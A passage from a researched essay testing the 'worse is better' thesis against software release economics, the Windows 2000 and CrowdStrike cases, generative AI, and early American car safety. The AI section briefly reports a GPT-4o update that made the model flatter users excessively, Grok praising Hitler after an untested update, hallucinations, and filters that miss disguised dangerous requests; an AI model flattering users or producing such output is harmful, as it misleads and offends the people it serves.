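Waldo's reply is hard to disprove, because almost any successful product is better than its rivals at something, and an observer who chooses the standard afterwards can always conclude that the better product won. In *Pen mightier than sword, yet scissors beat paper*, a response to Waldo, Bicking complained that "worse" and "better" could each mean so many things that the whole debate was "a semantic mess." Testing either theory requires a definition of quality that doesn't depend on sales.

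In *Does Quality Win?*, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) compared brands' quality with their market share in 19 markets for personal-computer products, including word processors, spreadsheets, web browsers and microprocessors, from the early 1980s to the late 1990s. They used magazine reviews to score each brand's quality every year. The leading brand changed often, and a brand that took the lead in quality usually took the lead in sales soon afterwards. The brands that came to dominate were the best ones rather than the earliest. In a later summary, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2014) put the delay between leading in quality and leading in sales at three to five years.

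Tellis and colleagues had chosen these markets because network effects should be strong there. A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful as more people use it, as a word processor does when colleagues exchange files. They found that network effects tended to help the better product, although many economists had feared that they would keep customers tied to an inferior one. Some customers choose on quality, and as more of them choose the better product, colleagues who copy them end up with it too.

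Ratchford (2009) called this evidence compelling for software, despite titling the commentary *Quality May Not Win*. The evidence counts against any suggestion that a poor product can keep its lead merely by being early, but it is weaker against the rest of Gabriel's argument. The competing programs in each market mostly ran on the same kind of computer, which leaves his main explanation, that simple software can run on machines its rivals can't run on, largely untested. The quality scores also covered speed and ease of use, not just reliability, so a program that crashed fairly often could still score highly.

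Gabriel's own talk gives another reason to doubt the value of early release. He quoted research by Tellis and Peter Golder on 50 markets, in which almost half of the first companies to enter had failed. The current leader was a true pioneer in only 11 percent of the markets. On average, the companies that did best had entered 13 years after the pioneers.

The thesis also has a poor record as a forecast. In 1992 Gabriel expected C++, an extension of C, to become the leading language of its type because of its worse-is-better qualities. A few years later he scored several languages against a checklist based on the same theory. He concluded that C++ might never get beyond a niche, and that the makers of Java were "turning a sure thing into a loss" by trying too hard to do the right thing. By 2000 he was complaining that C++ and Java were crowding out better languages. Because Gabriel used the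 theory to predict both success and failure for the same language, a few famous winners such as Unix, C and VHS are weak support for a general law.

That complaint comes from one of two papers Gabriel wrote for a conference panel in 2000, on opposite sides of the question. In *Back to the Future: Is Worse (Still) Better?*, he argued that a product with mass appeal can offer only what many people have in common, and that people then defend whatever has become popular. He described software written in Common Lisp that helped run NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. According to Gabriel, a NASA panel chose the software for an award, but a senior official refused to allow the award unless the software was rewritten in C.

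Gabriel argued the other side in *Back to the Future: Worse (Still) is Better!* (2000), comparing good software to a good house, which its inhabitants improve slowly, with attention to the smallest details. He thought that C and C++ suited this work because they gave programmers close control, and that their difficulty did no harm because there was merit in going slowly. He had originally argued that simple systems win because people can build them quickly. By 2000, "worse is better" was a name for several different theories, and Gabriel could not decide whether he believed it.

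### The comparison with generative AI

Some programmers have applied the slogan to AI. The essay *AI is Worse Is Better* cites a *Wired* survey of 730 software engineers, nearly three quarters of whom used large language models at least once a week. Critics complained that AI-written code was bloated, insecure and hard to maintain. The essay argues that it "doesn't really matter" whether they are right, because AI offers perhaps half of the right thing to almost anyone, through a very simple interface, for $20 a month. A chatbot's medical advice may be worse than a doctor's, but many people cannot get or afford a doctor.

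This applies Gabriel's argument about weak computers to people with poor alternatives, and to that extent the comparison works. That doesn't make the criticisms unimportant. The same essay mentions that programmers tried Devin, a product sold as the first AI software engineer, and quickly gave up on it. They were willing to use AI for code, but only if it was good enough.

Some early users also want something that older products never offered. Willison (2025) quotes the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who compares generative AI with the first personal computers. A bank could not run on them, but people bought them for other jobs, and decades later they could perhaps do the bank's work too. There may be no good alternative for a new kind of job, which makes users more willing to tolerate unreliability. Evans added that the equivalent jobs for generative AI were less clear.

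In other respects chatbots are almost the reverse of early Unix. The New Jersey designer keeps the code simple and accepts a worse interface. A chatbot has about the simplest interface possible, a box for typing requests, but it runs on a huge model that even its developers do not fully understand. It will also attempt almost any request, whereas Unix left out difficult cases. Leading models are very expensive to build and need far more computing power than an ordinary laptop has. People with weak computers can use them because the developer runs the model in a data centre and sends back only the answers. Cheap access can therefore help AI spread as portability helped Unix, but these models lack the low cost and simple code that made Unix easy for others to copy.

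University programmers who had the source code could repair Unix themselves, but users of a closed AI model can only build safeguards around it. *Classic Reread*, an anonymous blog post, places the coding tools Claude Code and Codex in Gabriel's tradition because they entered everyday work while still unstable. It lists tests, verification and sandboxes (restricted environments) as later repairs. These resemble Python's automatic retry more than a correction to Unix, because they leave the underlying model unchanged.

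A chatbot's errors are harder to detect than an interrupted call in Unix. When Unix abandoned an interrupted call, it returned an error code, so a careful programmer could detect the failure and handle it. When a chatbot hallucinates, presenting a false statement as fact, there is usually no error code, and the false answer may look exactly like a true one.

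## Releasing software with known bugs and repairing it later

Gabriel advised developers to cut features rather than release bugs. Many software companies instead release a program with a long list of known bugs and later send out patches, which correct copies already in use. Customers may resent this, but it doesn't always harm them.

### Why a large market favours early release

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models how a company chooses when to release a program and how much to invest in repairing it afterwards. If the company waits, it can remove more bugs before release, but customers have to wait longer for the program.

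A patch is a fixed cost, since the company pays its programmers once to write it and can then send it to any number of customers for almost nothing. Suppose a bug costs $200,000 to fix and the fix is worth $0.50 to each customer. The fix breaks even at 400,000 customers. With 100,000 customers it is worth only $50,000 in total, which doesn't cover the cost, while with 10 million it is worth $5 million.

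The size of the market also affects the best release date. Suppose the company could remove the same bug before release by waiting three months. Customers value three more months of use at $1 each. The bug costs each of them $1.20 if it stays in the program, or $0.70 if a patch arrives later. Without a patch, early release leaves each customer 20 cents worse off than waiting would. With a patch, it leaves each customer 30 cents better off. For 10 million customers that adds up to $3 million, far more than the $200,000 patch costs, so the company should release early and repair the program later. For 100,000 customers it adds up to only $30,000, and the company should wait. (This ignores the cost of the extra testing and assumes that the company can charge customers for what they gain.)

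The cost of repairing a physical product rises with the number sold. Microsoft, for example, had to repair broken Xboxes one at a time. In the model, market size therefore has no effect on the quality of physical goods. If costs are otherwise comparable, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods, but invests more in support afterwards.

Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, even though its customers cannot go elsewhere. A monopolist keeps its price high by selling to fewer people, and a smaller market makes patches less worthwhile. For example, a program's million potential users might gain $300,000 from its early release, while the patch would cost $200,000, so releasing early would benefit society. If the monopolist's price keeps half of them away, the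 gain falls to $150,000, which is less than the cost of the patch, and the company waits.

An earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), also modeled competition. In that model, the company that offers customers more value releases its product earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and invests more in patches. Its customers get a buggier program at first, but they can use it sooner and get better support.

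Many companies now run programs on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) extends the model to this arrangement and finds that the company does best to release earlier, with more defects, and to fix a smaller share of them, even though it bears more of the cost of any failure. It still makes a larger profit than a company whose customers run the program themselves. Even then, the program may have fewer defects than would be best for society, because removing defects also costs money.

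A buggy release is therefore not in itself a market failure. But these results are about idealised companies, and there is less evidence about real ones. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, found that the time a company took to patch a security flaw depended on its direct rivals and also on companies in other markets whose products shared the flaw.

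### Patches that customers do not install

A patch only protects customers who install it. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) tracked more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations that used Apache, a free program for running websites, between 2000 and 2018. Of these organisations, 57% used versions with severe security flaws even when secure versions were available, and nearly 76% put off updates for severe flaws for at least six months.

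The updates were free, but installing them took work. Organisations installed small updates, and updates that only fixed security flaws, faster than large ones that changed many things at once. Websites that had many visitors or earned money from them had more to lose from an attack, yet they were more likely to run vulnerable versions.

Delays in installing updates can cause serious harm. In 2017 attackers exploited a flaw in software at Britain's National Health Service, which had to cancel thousands of operations. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues note that a fix had been available for more than a month. That year attackers also exposed the personal information of over 143 million people through the website of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, two months after a patch came out.

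Delays also change the company's calculation. If only half its customers install the $200,000 fix, it needs 800,000 customers instead of 400,000 to break even. If customers will not install the patch, the company has less reason to write it and more reason to test the program properly before release.

### Lock-in and insecure software

A company may also hurry because being early brings lasting advantages. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) explains insecure software mainly by the incentives of the people who make and buy it. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, started from three features of the industry: programs have network effects, extra copies cost almost nothing to make, and customers often find it costly to switch to a rival, which economists call lock-in.

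Each of these features helps the leading company pull further ahead, so companies want to enter the market quickly. Anderson described Microsoft's supposed philosophy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He thought this was perfectly rational in many markets of this kind, though cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

Lock-in lowers the value of a customer's alternatives. When the bookkeeper had a rival method worth $9 per invoice and stood to lose $30 from a mistake, her tolerance threshold was only 2.5%. If moving her records and learning the new method would cost her the equivalent of $4 per invoice, the rival is worth only $5 to her, and her threshold rises to 12.5%, so her program's error rate can be five times as high before she has reason to leave.

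Security also suffers because a company that wants its operating system to dominate has to attract other developers to write the programs customers want, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson used this to explain why Microsoft sold Windows 95 and 98 with little security, and why most programs on Windows NT, its more secure business system, could bypass its protections. He added that buyers struggle to tell secure products from insecure ones, so good security products can disappear from the market, as good used cars do in Akerlof's example.

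Tellis and colleagues found that the best personal-computer software usually took the lead within a few years, which should have happened less often if lock-in were as strong as Anderson suggests. But they measured quality by magazine reviews, and a reviewer can judge a program's speed and features much more easily than its resistance to attack. Competition may therefore have improved the qualities customers could see while doing much less for security.

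Some of the harm also falls on people other than the software's users. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 to protect their own computers but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. A patch that mainly protects strangers may bring in no revenue even if it is very valuable to society.

Anderson also doubted that repairing bugs one by one could make a large program secure. He considered a program with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests it for 1,000 hours will find about one bug. A defender who tests it for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the defender has probably missed the one the attacker found. (Anderson gives figures of 100,000 bugs and 10%, which don't follow from his assumptions,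 but the attacker has the advantage either way.) Patches work better against accidental failures than against attacks, because a company can start with the bugs that customers meet most often, while an attacker needs only one bug that the company has missed.

### The leaked memo about Windows 2000

Anderson's example of a program with a million bugs was Windows 2000, a version of Microsoft's operating system for businesses. A few days before it went on sale on 17 February 2000, the journalist Mary Jo Foley reported on a leaked internal memo that listed more than 63,000 "potential known defects". According to the forum post *Well, the word is out* (sixfoot6, 2000), the memo included this sentence about Microsoft's customers: "They want these defects corrected." Microsoft replied that "all software ships with issues" and that it had tested this system more thoroughly than any before it.

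The figure of 63,000 bugs made Windows 2000 look worse than it was. The Register's *Bugs, Gartner and Dell rain on Win2k's parade* (2000) called it "severely misleading", because many entries concerned code that worked but was less elegant than Microsoft wanted. Maunder's *63 000 bugs in Windows 2000* (2000) reported that the list included feature requests and programmers' notes about unfinished work. Both put the number of entries likely to cause real problems at about 28,000. The full 63,000 came to fewer than two per thousand lines of code.

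The number of defects in a system is also a poor guide to how often it fails. *Windows 2000 Dependability* (Murphy and Levidow, 2000) reports data on Microsoft's previous system, Windows NT 4.0. At one customer with 1,180 servers, 65% of shutdowns were planned, usually to install or configure something or as a precaution, and only 14% were caused by failures of the system itself. In separate reports to Microsoft, 43% of system failures were traced to the core of Windows, and most of the rest to drivers (the programs that control devices), anti-virus software and faulty hardware. If that share also held for this customer, removing every bug in the core of Windows would have prevented only about 6% of its shutdowns (43% of 14%).

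Murphy and Levidow admitted that this was a simplification, since some planned shutdowns were a response to bugs. They also found that customers' satisfaction with Windows did not match how often they had to restart their computers. Microsoft spent $162 million on testing Windows 2000 and redesigned it so that 60 kinds of configuration change no longer required a restart. Customers might well notice that redesign more than the removal of several thousand obscure bugs.

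Windows 2000 sold fairly well. Microsoft (2000) estimated that customers had obtained more than a million copies in less than a month, and reported fewer support calls per copy than for any of its earlier operating systems. It expected to pass 3 million copies by the end of June (*Demand for Windows 2000 Exceeds Expectations*, 2000). But Redmond Channel Partner (2000) calculated that sales had halved in the second month, and noted that Microsoft had sold nearly 2 million copies of Windows NT a month in 1999. The early Windows 2000 figures left out large corporate agreements, so the gap between the two may have been smaller than it looks.

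Many analysts had advised companies to wait for the first service pack, a large bundle of patches that Microsoft planned for that summer. A company that waits leaves less patient customers to find the worst bugs. Lock-in also helped Microsoft. The Register's *MS claims Win2k sells million in first month* (2000) said Microsoft could easily make an operating system succeed because its customers were committed to Windows: "where else are they going to go?"

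The case therefore counts against the broad claim only if "unreliable" means having many known defects. Customers bought a system with thousands of them, but had reason to think it would fail less often than the one they already used.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is better evidence about failures that do serious damage. The security company's Falcon program watches computers for signs of attack and has deep access to Windows, so a fault in it can crash the whole machine. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world.

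The accident was much worse because CrowdStrike could send a faulty file to millions of computers as cheaply as a good one. It withdrew the file within hours, but many of the computers could no longer start properly and so could not download the correction. Technicians had to repair them by hand. Companies that release software and patch it later assume they can repair every copy for almost nothing, which this fault made impossible.

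Sending the update to a few customers first would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed and waited to see what happened, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Delta Air Lines argues that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

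Delta says the outage disrupted the plans of 1.3 million customers and cost it more than $500 million, according to GigaLaw's *Delta Air Lines Sues CrowdStrike for 'Catastrophic' Software Update* (2024). CrowdStrike disputes responsibility for much of that. Its lawyer asked why other airlines had recovered much faster and put the company's liability at less than $10 million, Fortune (2024) reported.

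Very few customers left. In the first full quarter after the outage, from August to October 2024, CrowdStrike (2024) reported a gross retention rate above 97%, meaning that it kept almost all its subscription revenue from existing customers. Its total revenue was $1.01 billion, 29% more than a year earlier. Its later results were also strong:

| Quarter ending | Annual value of subscriptions | Growth over the year | Net increase during the quarter |
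|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $4.92 billion | 23% | $265 million |
| October 2026 | $6.26 billion | 27% | $419 million |

The figures for 2025 come from CrowdStrike (2025) and those for 2026 from secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). The outage seems to have hurt new sales. CrowdStrike said the $265 million increase was 73% larger than a year earlier, so the increase in the quarter after the outage must have been only about $153 million. The company has since recovered enough to reach quarterly revenue of $1.58 billion in late 2026 and to agree to buy Zscaler, another security company, for about $43.9 billion in shares.

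Customers had good reasons to stay. One disastrous update in years of service is a very low failure rate, even if the loss was enormous. Going without protection would have exposed them to attack, and replacing security software on thousands of computers is slow and expensive. A rival's product might need similar access to Windows and carry a similar risk. The retention figures therefore show only that most customers did not think they would do better by leaving. They may still have considered the outage unacceptable.

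### Who pays for faulty software

CrowdStrike may never have to pay for most of the damage. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrower fraud claim. But according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, the ruling limits damages to the cap in the companies' contract, probably less than $10 million. That would be under 2% of what Delta says it lost. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas dismissed airline passengers' class action against CrowdStrike because a law deregulating the airlines blocks such claims under state law, according to CrowdStrike (2025).

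United Airlines may have recovered more. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reported in July 2026 that the airline's insurer had refused to cover United's losses from the outage and had told a federal court that third parties had already compensated the airline in full. The insurer would benefit if the court accepted that claim.

Liability can change how carefully a company behaves. Anderson compared cash machine fraud in several countries. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively.

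Software companies have usually put themselves in the position of the European banks. Their licences commonly disclaim any promise that the program will work and limit damages to a small sum, often the price of the product. The European Union's 2024 revised Product Liability Directive will restrict this for some kinds of harm. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence if a defect kills or injures someone, damages private property or destroys personal data. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability in their licences, and they can also be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply a necessary security update. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed outside any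 business. It protects individuals rather than companies and does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Delta or passengers who only missed their flights.

### Which AI faults can developers patch?

Most chatbots run in the developer's data centre, so the developer can change one for all its users at once, without anyone installing anything. A $200,000 correction to a chatbot with 100 million users pays for itself if it is worth a fifth of a cent to each user. By Arora and colleagues' reasoning, this gives developers a strong incentive to release early and repair later.

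How well a repair works depends on the fault. If the chatbot's website loses a user's conversations, the developer can fix the problem like any other software bug. If the model gives out dangerous instructions, the developer can add a filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. A filter can be ready much sooner than a new model, but it works only on faults it can recognise. It will miss some dangerous requests, especially when users disguise them, and block some harmless ones. Hallucinations are much harder to filter than dangerous instructions.

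A developer can also go back to an earlier version. OpenAI did this within days of releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. This works well when an update introduced the fault, but every version of a language model hallucinates to some extent, so restoring an earlier one would not eliminate the problem.

That leaves retraining the model, which is much less precise than correcting code. A programmer who finds the line that miscalculates a tax can change it and check which other parts of the program use the result. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and its developer usually can't trace a mistake to a small group of them. Suppose a model attributes a novel to the wrong author. Its developer can train it on the correct answer, but the model may still give the wrong one when a user phrases the question differently, or it may start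 crediting the right author with other people's books. Similarly, extra training against flattery could make a model needlessly disagreeable.

Ordinary patches cause new faults too, as CrowdStrike's did, but programmers can often see from the code which functions a change might affect. After retraining a model, developers have to rely mostly on tests, which cover only a tiny share of the requests users will make. Sending every change to all users at once therefore carries the same danger as it did for CrowdStrike. The untested update that led Grok to praise Hitler, for example, reached the public immediately.

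Developers have less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can publish a better version, but people may keep using the old one for years, as with Apache, and can remove a filter that came with it. If the developer later finds a serious fault, it cannot withdraw the copies people already have.

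## Mass adoption of the car at very high death rates

Americans bought cars by the million long before cars were reasonably safe. Cars have killed people from the start, whereas the harm from faulty software is usually lost time, money or data.

The longest record is the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026). It reports deaths, including those of pedestrians, per 100 million vehicle-miles (the total distance driven by all vehicles).

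| Year | Vehicles | Distance driven (miles) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 312,000 | 2.59 billion | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1921 | 10.5 million | 55 billion | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1937 | 30.1 million | 270 billion | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1966 | 93.9 million | 926 billion | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 2024 | 297.5 million | 3,294 billion | 39,254 | 1.19 |

Between 1909 and 1937, the distance driven grew about 104-fold, while deaths per mile driven fell by 69%. Yearly deaths therefore rose about 32-fold (104 × 0.31). Deaths relative to population peaked in 1937, at 30.8 per 100,000 people, or about one American in every 3,200, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*.

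Newspapers reported car accidents from the beginning, so buyers knew that cars were dangerous. If "unreliable" includes "likely to kill people", the broad claim is wrong about the car. But the car itself did not cause every road death. Many drivers crashed because they were drunk, reckless or untrained, and the death rate measures the combined danger of cars, drivers and roads.

The risk on each drive was also small, even though the country's death rate was high. In 1909 there was one death for every 2.2 million miles driven, so a ten-mile drive had about one chance in 220,000 of killing anyone. Under the adoption rule, a driver with no other way to make the trip would be better off staying home only if a death was more than 220,000 times as bad for him as the trip was good. Some of the dead were pedestrians, whose deaths were less bad for him than his own would be. But if Americans had driven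 as far in 1909 as they did in 2024, the 1909 rate would have meant about 1.5 million deaths that year.

### How far to trust the early figures

Early traffic deaths are better documented than miles driven. For 1913, the National Safety Council reports 4,200 deaths and the federal table lists 4,079. The Council says 1923 was the first year for which anyone estimated mileage, so the federal death rates for earlier years must rely on mileage reconstructed later. Even for 1923, the Council reports 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles, while the federal table lists 21.02.

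Some of the early mileage figures are hard to believe. Dividing miles by vehicles gives an average of 12,500 miles per vehicle in 1900, more than in 2024, even though most roads were dirt and cars were slow and often broke down. The same calculation gives 8,300 miles for 1909 but only about 5,200 for 1920. If cars in 1909 averaged 5,200 miles, the death rate that year was about 73 per 100 million miles instead of 45.

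Deaths per vehicle avoid this problem. There was one death for every 266 vehicles in 1909, one for every 795 in 1937 and one for every 7,600 in 2024. By this measure, the death rate fell 67% between 1909 and 1937, close to the 69% fall per mile. The improvement is therefore real, even if the per-mile rate for 1909 is little better than a guess.

### Horses killed people too

An early motorist's main alternative was a horse, which was also dangerous. Morris (2007), in *From Horse Power to Horsepower*, reports that horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed 200 people in New York in 1900. Motor vehicles killed 36 people nationwide that year. Horses bolted, kicked and trampled bystanders, and carriages were top-heavy and hard to stop.

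Morris argues that horse-drawn vehicles were far deadlier than modern cars. In Chicago in 1916 they killed 16.9 people per 10,000 vehicles, nearly seven times the city's death rate per car in 1997. But the cars of the time were deadlier too. Motor vehicles killed 21.5 people per 10,000 vehicles nationwide in 1916, somewhat more than horse-drawn vehicles did in Chicago. By then Chicago had more cars than horse-drawn vehicles, according to the Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business*.

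Comparisons per mile are even rougher. *More Accidents With Horses*, a 1949 newspaper item based partly on figures from the car makers' association, put the death rate for horse travel in 1909 at 30 per 100 million miles. The federal rate for cars that year was about 50% higher. Car makers had no reason to make horses look safe, so the true gap may have been wider.

An article from 1910, reprinted in Click Americana's *Automobiles were the safest way to travel back in 1910*, defended the car by pointing out that horses had killed three times as many people the year before. This was a poor defence because, by the car makers' figures, the country's 26 million horses and mules travelled about 13 billion miles in 1909, five times as far as all its motor vehicles. On those figures, cars killed about two-thirds more people per mile.

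A commission set up by Chicago's coroner found that cars had fewer accidents than horse-drawn vehicles, about 12 for every 5 million miles travelled compared with about 26, according to the newspaper report *Streets Safer Than the Chicago Homes*. These figures cover accidents rather than deaths, and a slow collision with a cart may have done less harm than a fast one with a car.

Mile for mile, early cars were probably more dangerous than horses, but not many times more. Cars also travelled much further. If the average horse covered 500 miles a year and the average car 8,300, a car was about 25 times as likely as a horse to kill someone in a given year. A buyer who thought only about the next trip could easily miss this higher yearly risk.

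### What buyers got in return

People at the time mostly thought the car was safer than the horse. The historian James Flink, in *The Car Culture*, says the public also considered it cleaner, cheaper to run and more reliable. Even crude car brakes worked much better than those on a carriage, and many people were afraid of horses. A car also did not get tired, which mattered to country doctors, who were among the first buyers in almost every town.

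Above all, the car was fast and could go anywhere with a road. Trains and electric trams were also fast, but they ran only where there was track. In 1903 a trade magazine complained that the public was no longer satisfied with a car that matched the speed of a horse and buggy, and wanted one four to six times as fast for the same money.

City governments had reasons to welcome the car. Horses left about 2.5 million pounds of manure on New York's streets every day, and the city had to remove some 15,000 dead horses a year. Flies that bred in the manure spread typhoid and other diseases, so horses also caused deaths that were not counted in accident figures. Many people therefore expected the car to make cities healthier. Flink notes that nobody foresaw how harmful exhaust fumes would become.

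The early car was expensive, and many families could not recover its cost. Tests suggested that a car did three times as much work as a horse for the same running costs, but the average owner didn't drive enough to benefit. In 1905 the members of the main manufacturers' association charged an average of $1,784 per car. Prices then fell. Stewart Brand's *Three Maintenance Philosophies Fought for Control of the Auto Industry* gives the price of Ford's Model T as $825 in 1908, $345 in 1916 and $260 in 1925. Over the same 17 years, the number of motor vehicles in the United States rose from about 200,000 to 20 million.

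Lower prices attracted people for whom a car had been a luxury, and cars also became safer per mile as prices fell, so we can't tell from the sales figures how many of these buyers would have accepted the dangers of 1909. But demand already exceeded supply in that decade, when cars were at their most dangerous and manufacturers sold them for cash, without any warranty.

### Punctures, breakdowns and broken arms

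Early cars were also mechanically unreliable. A driver could easily get half a dozen flat tyres in an afternoon on country roads, according to Farm Collector's *Driving an Early Automobile*. There was no breakdown service to call, so experienced drivers carried two or three spare tyres, several inner tubes, a pump and a patching kit. One magazine advised drivers never to leave home without baling wire and a ball of twine, HistoryNet reports.

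Even starting the engine was risky. The driver turned a crank at the front of the car, and if the engine backfired, the crank could spin back and break his arm. The electric starter arrived in 1912, but many people kept driving cars without one. Hartselle Enquirer's *A Look Back* reprints an August 1926 report from an Alabama newspaper that three people in one county had arms broken this way.

Manufacturers tried to change the car's reputation with long public drives. In the autumn of 1901 the carmaker Ransom Olds sent an employee 820 miles from Detroit to New York in one of his $650 cars. The roads were very muddy, and the journey took more than a week at an average driving speed of 14 miles an hour. Olds sold 750 cars in New York the next year, a record. In 1905, 34 cars entered an 870-mile tour of New England, most of them driven by people who worked for the industry. Seven failed to finish,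 but one participant declared that the car was now "almost foolproof".

Flink writes that by 1907 the public no longer needed to be convinced, and fuel-economy contests had replaced reliability contests. Scientific American's *New $500 Cars Rarely Fail* (1917), a reprint of a January 1917 article, stated that failures caused by poor engine or chassis design were "practically unknown on even the cheapest cars". This may have been true of broken axles, but it left out punctures and failures caused by poor maintenance, and the cheapest cars needed a lot of maintenance.

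The Model T had 24 points that its owner had to grease regularly. It had no oil pump or filter, and its simple cooling system clogged easily. When the engine would not start, the owner might hold a screwdriver near each spark plug while someone else turned the crank, to check for a spark. Like the designers of Unix, Ford kept the product simple and left some of the work to its users. Many of them lived on farms and were used to mending machines. The car had only about 100 different parts, and they were cheap to replace. Breakdowns that owners could repair in half an hour annoyed them but did not make them go back to horses.

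More reliable cars were available. In 1907 Rolls-Royce drove its Silver Ghost 14,000 miles through England and Scotland, and the official observer recorded no breakdowns apart from punctures. Brand estimates that the company made nearly 8,000 cars in 20 years, while Ford made over 15 million. Electric cars were simple, clean and easy to start, and Henry Ford's wife, Clara, drove one into the 1930s. But her type of car cost about $3,000, ten times as much as a Model T, and could not travel far from a charger.

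Car owners gradually had less repair work to do as garages spread and cars improved, and a YMCA school that had taught motorists to fix their own cars closed in 1926. But road deaths continued to rise for decades after cars had become mechanically dependable.

### Fifty years of improvement without federal standards

At first, American governments did little about car safety. In 1909 only twelve states and the District of Columbia required every driver to have a licence, and most states that issued licences did so by post, without a test. Motorists had been asking for examinations since about 1905. Speed limits were strictest in 1905 and 1906, then loosened as more people bought cars. European governments regulated how manufacturers built cars, while many American models failed to meet even the very low safety standards of the time. Flink thinks this made American cars cheaper and helped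 them spread.

Even so, the death rate fell by 77% between 1921 and 1966, before federal rules on car design could have had any effect. Highway departments paved roads, straightened curves and separated opposing traffic. Cities introduced stop signs, traffic lights and one-way streets, several of which William Phelps Eno had devised to reduce accidents with horses, according to Morris. More states tested drivers. Manufacturers fitted brakes to all four wheels, replaced wooden bodies with steel and used glass that was less likely to cut people. Hospitals also became better at saving the injured, especially once they had blood banks and antibiotics.

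Nobody has convincingly shown how much each of these changes contributed. The US CDC described the fall in the death rate since 1925 as a successful "public health response", but that phrase covers almost everything anyone did to make roads safer. Some of the improvement probably came from practice, as drivers and pedestrians who had grown up with cars replaced those who had not.

Deaths per mile driven fell, but not fast enough to offset the growth in traffic. Americans drove almost 17 times as far in 1966 as in 1921, and yearly deaths nearly quadrupled. The yearly figures in the federal table add up to about 1.5 million deaths by the end of 1966. Protesters had demanded stricter controls on cars since the early years, but Americans had built their suburbs, shops and jobs around driving, and few could easily give it up.

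Mass adoption therefore came decades before the car was reasonably safe. The history also fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations test a technology on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. Millions of people separately decided to buy a car, without anyone first trying it at low stakes and approving it for general use. None of them had to consider what would happen when everyone else did the same.

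### Did safety sell cars?

Car makers could have competed to make crashes less deadly. In the early 1950s, researchers at Cornell University studied accident reports and found that people thrown from a car were more than twice as likely to suffer a serious injury as those who stayed inside. Many motorists believed the opposite and thought a seat belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car.

With its 1956 models, Ford tested whether safety would sell cars. All of them had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to collapse slowly against the driver's chest, and buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% and set aside a third of it to promote these features. Chevrolet, its main rival, advertised speed and style and sold more cars. In January 1956 Ford's management ordered a change of emphasis, and by late summer its advertisements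 no longer mentioned safety. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

Ronan (1979) rejected this conclusion in *Seat Belts*, a study for the US transport department. The whole industry had a bad year in 1956, but Ford's market share rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. According to Ford, about one buyer in seven ordered seat belts and more than 40% ordered the padding, whereas only 4% of customers had chosen power steering in its first year. Demand for belts was so much higher than expected that Ford ran short of buckles. Some Ford officials believed that the campaign had sold an extra 200,000 cars.

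Ronan also repeats the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's claim that General Motors pressed Ford to stop. According to Nader, a General Motors executive phoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to complain that talk of crashes was bad for the whole industry. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* says the reasons for Ford's retreat are still disputed.

The reassessment is partly persuasive. The campaign evidently did not ruin Ford's sales, but the market figures do not prove that it helped. Ford's share rose by more in 1957, to 30.4%, after the company had returned to advertising style and power. Six in seven customers did not buy belts, even though Ford supplied them at cost. Nash, a smaller company, fitted belts to 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them.

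Customers who did want seat belts had trouble choosing good ones. The product-testing group Consumers Union tried 39 brands in 1956, and two thirds failed to meet minimum standards. Drivers could not identify a substandard belt by looking at it, and would find out only when it failed in a crash.

Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat delayed seat belts by ten years and caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. This is almost certainly too high, because it is ten times the 20,000 lives a year that Ford estimated belts would save if everyone used them. Even if every new car had come with belts from 1956, most people would have kept driving older cars for several years, and many owners of new cars would not have worn the belts. No state required people to wear them until New York did in 1984.

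### The 1966 laws and the dispute over their effects

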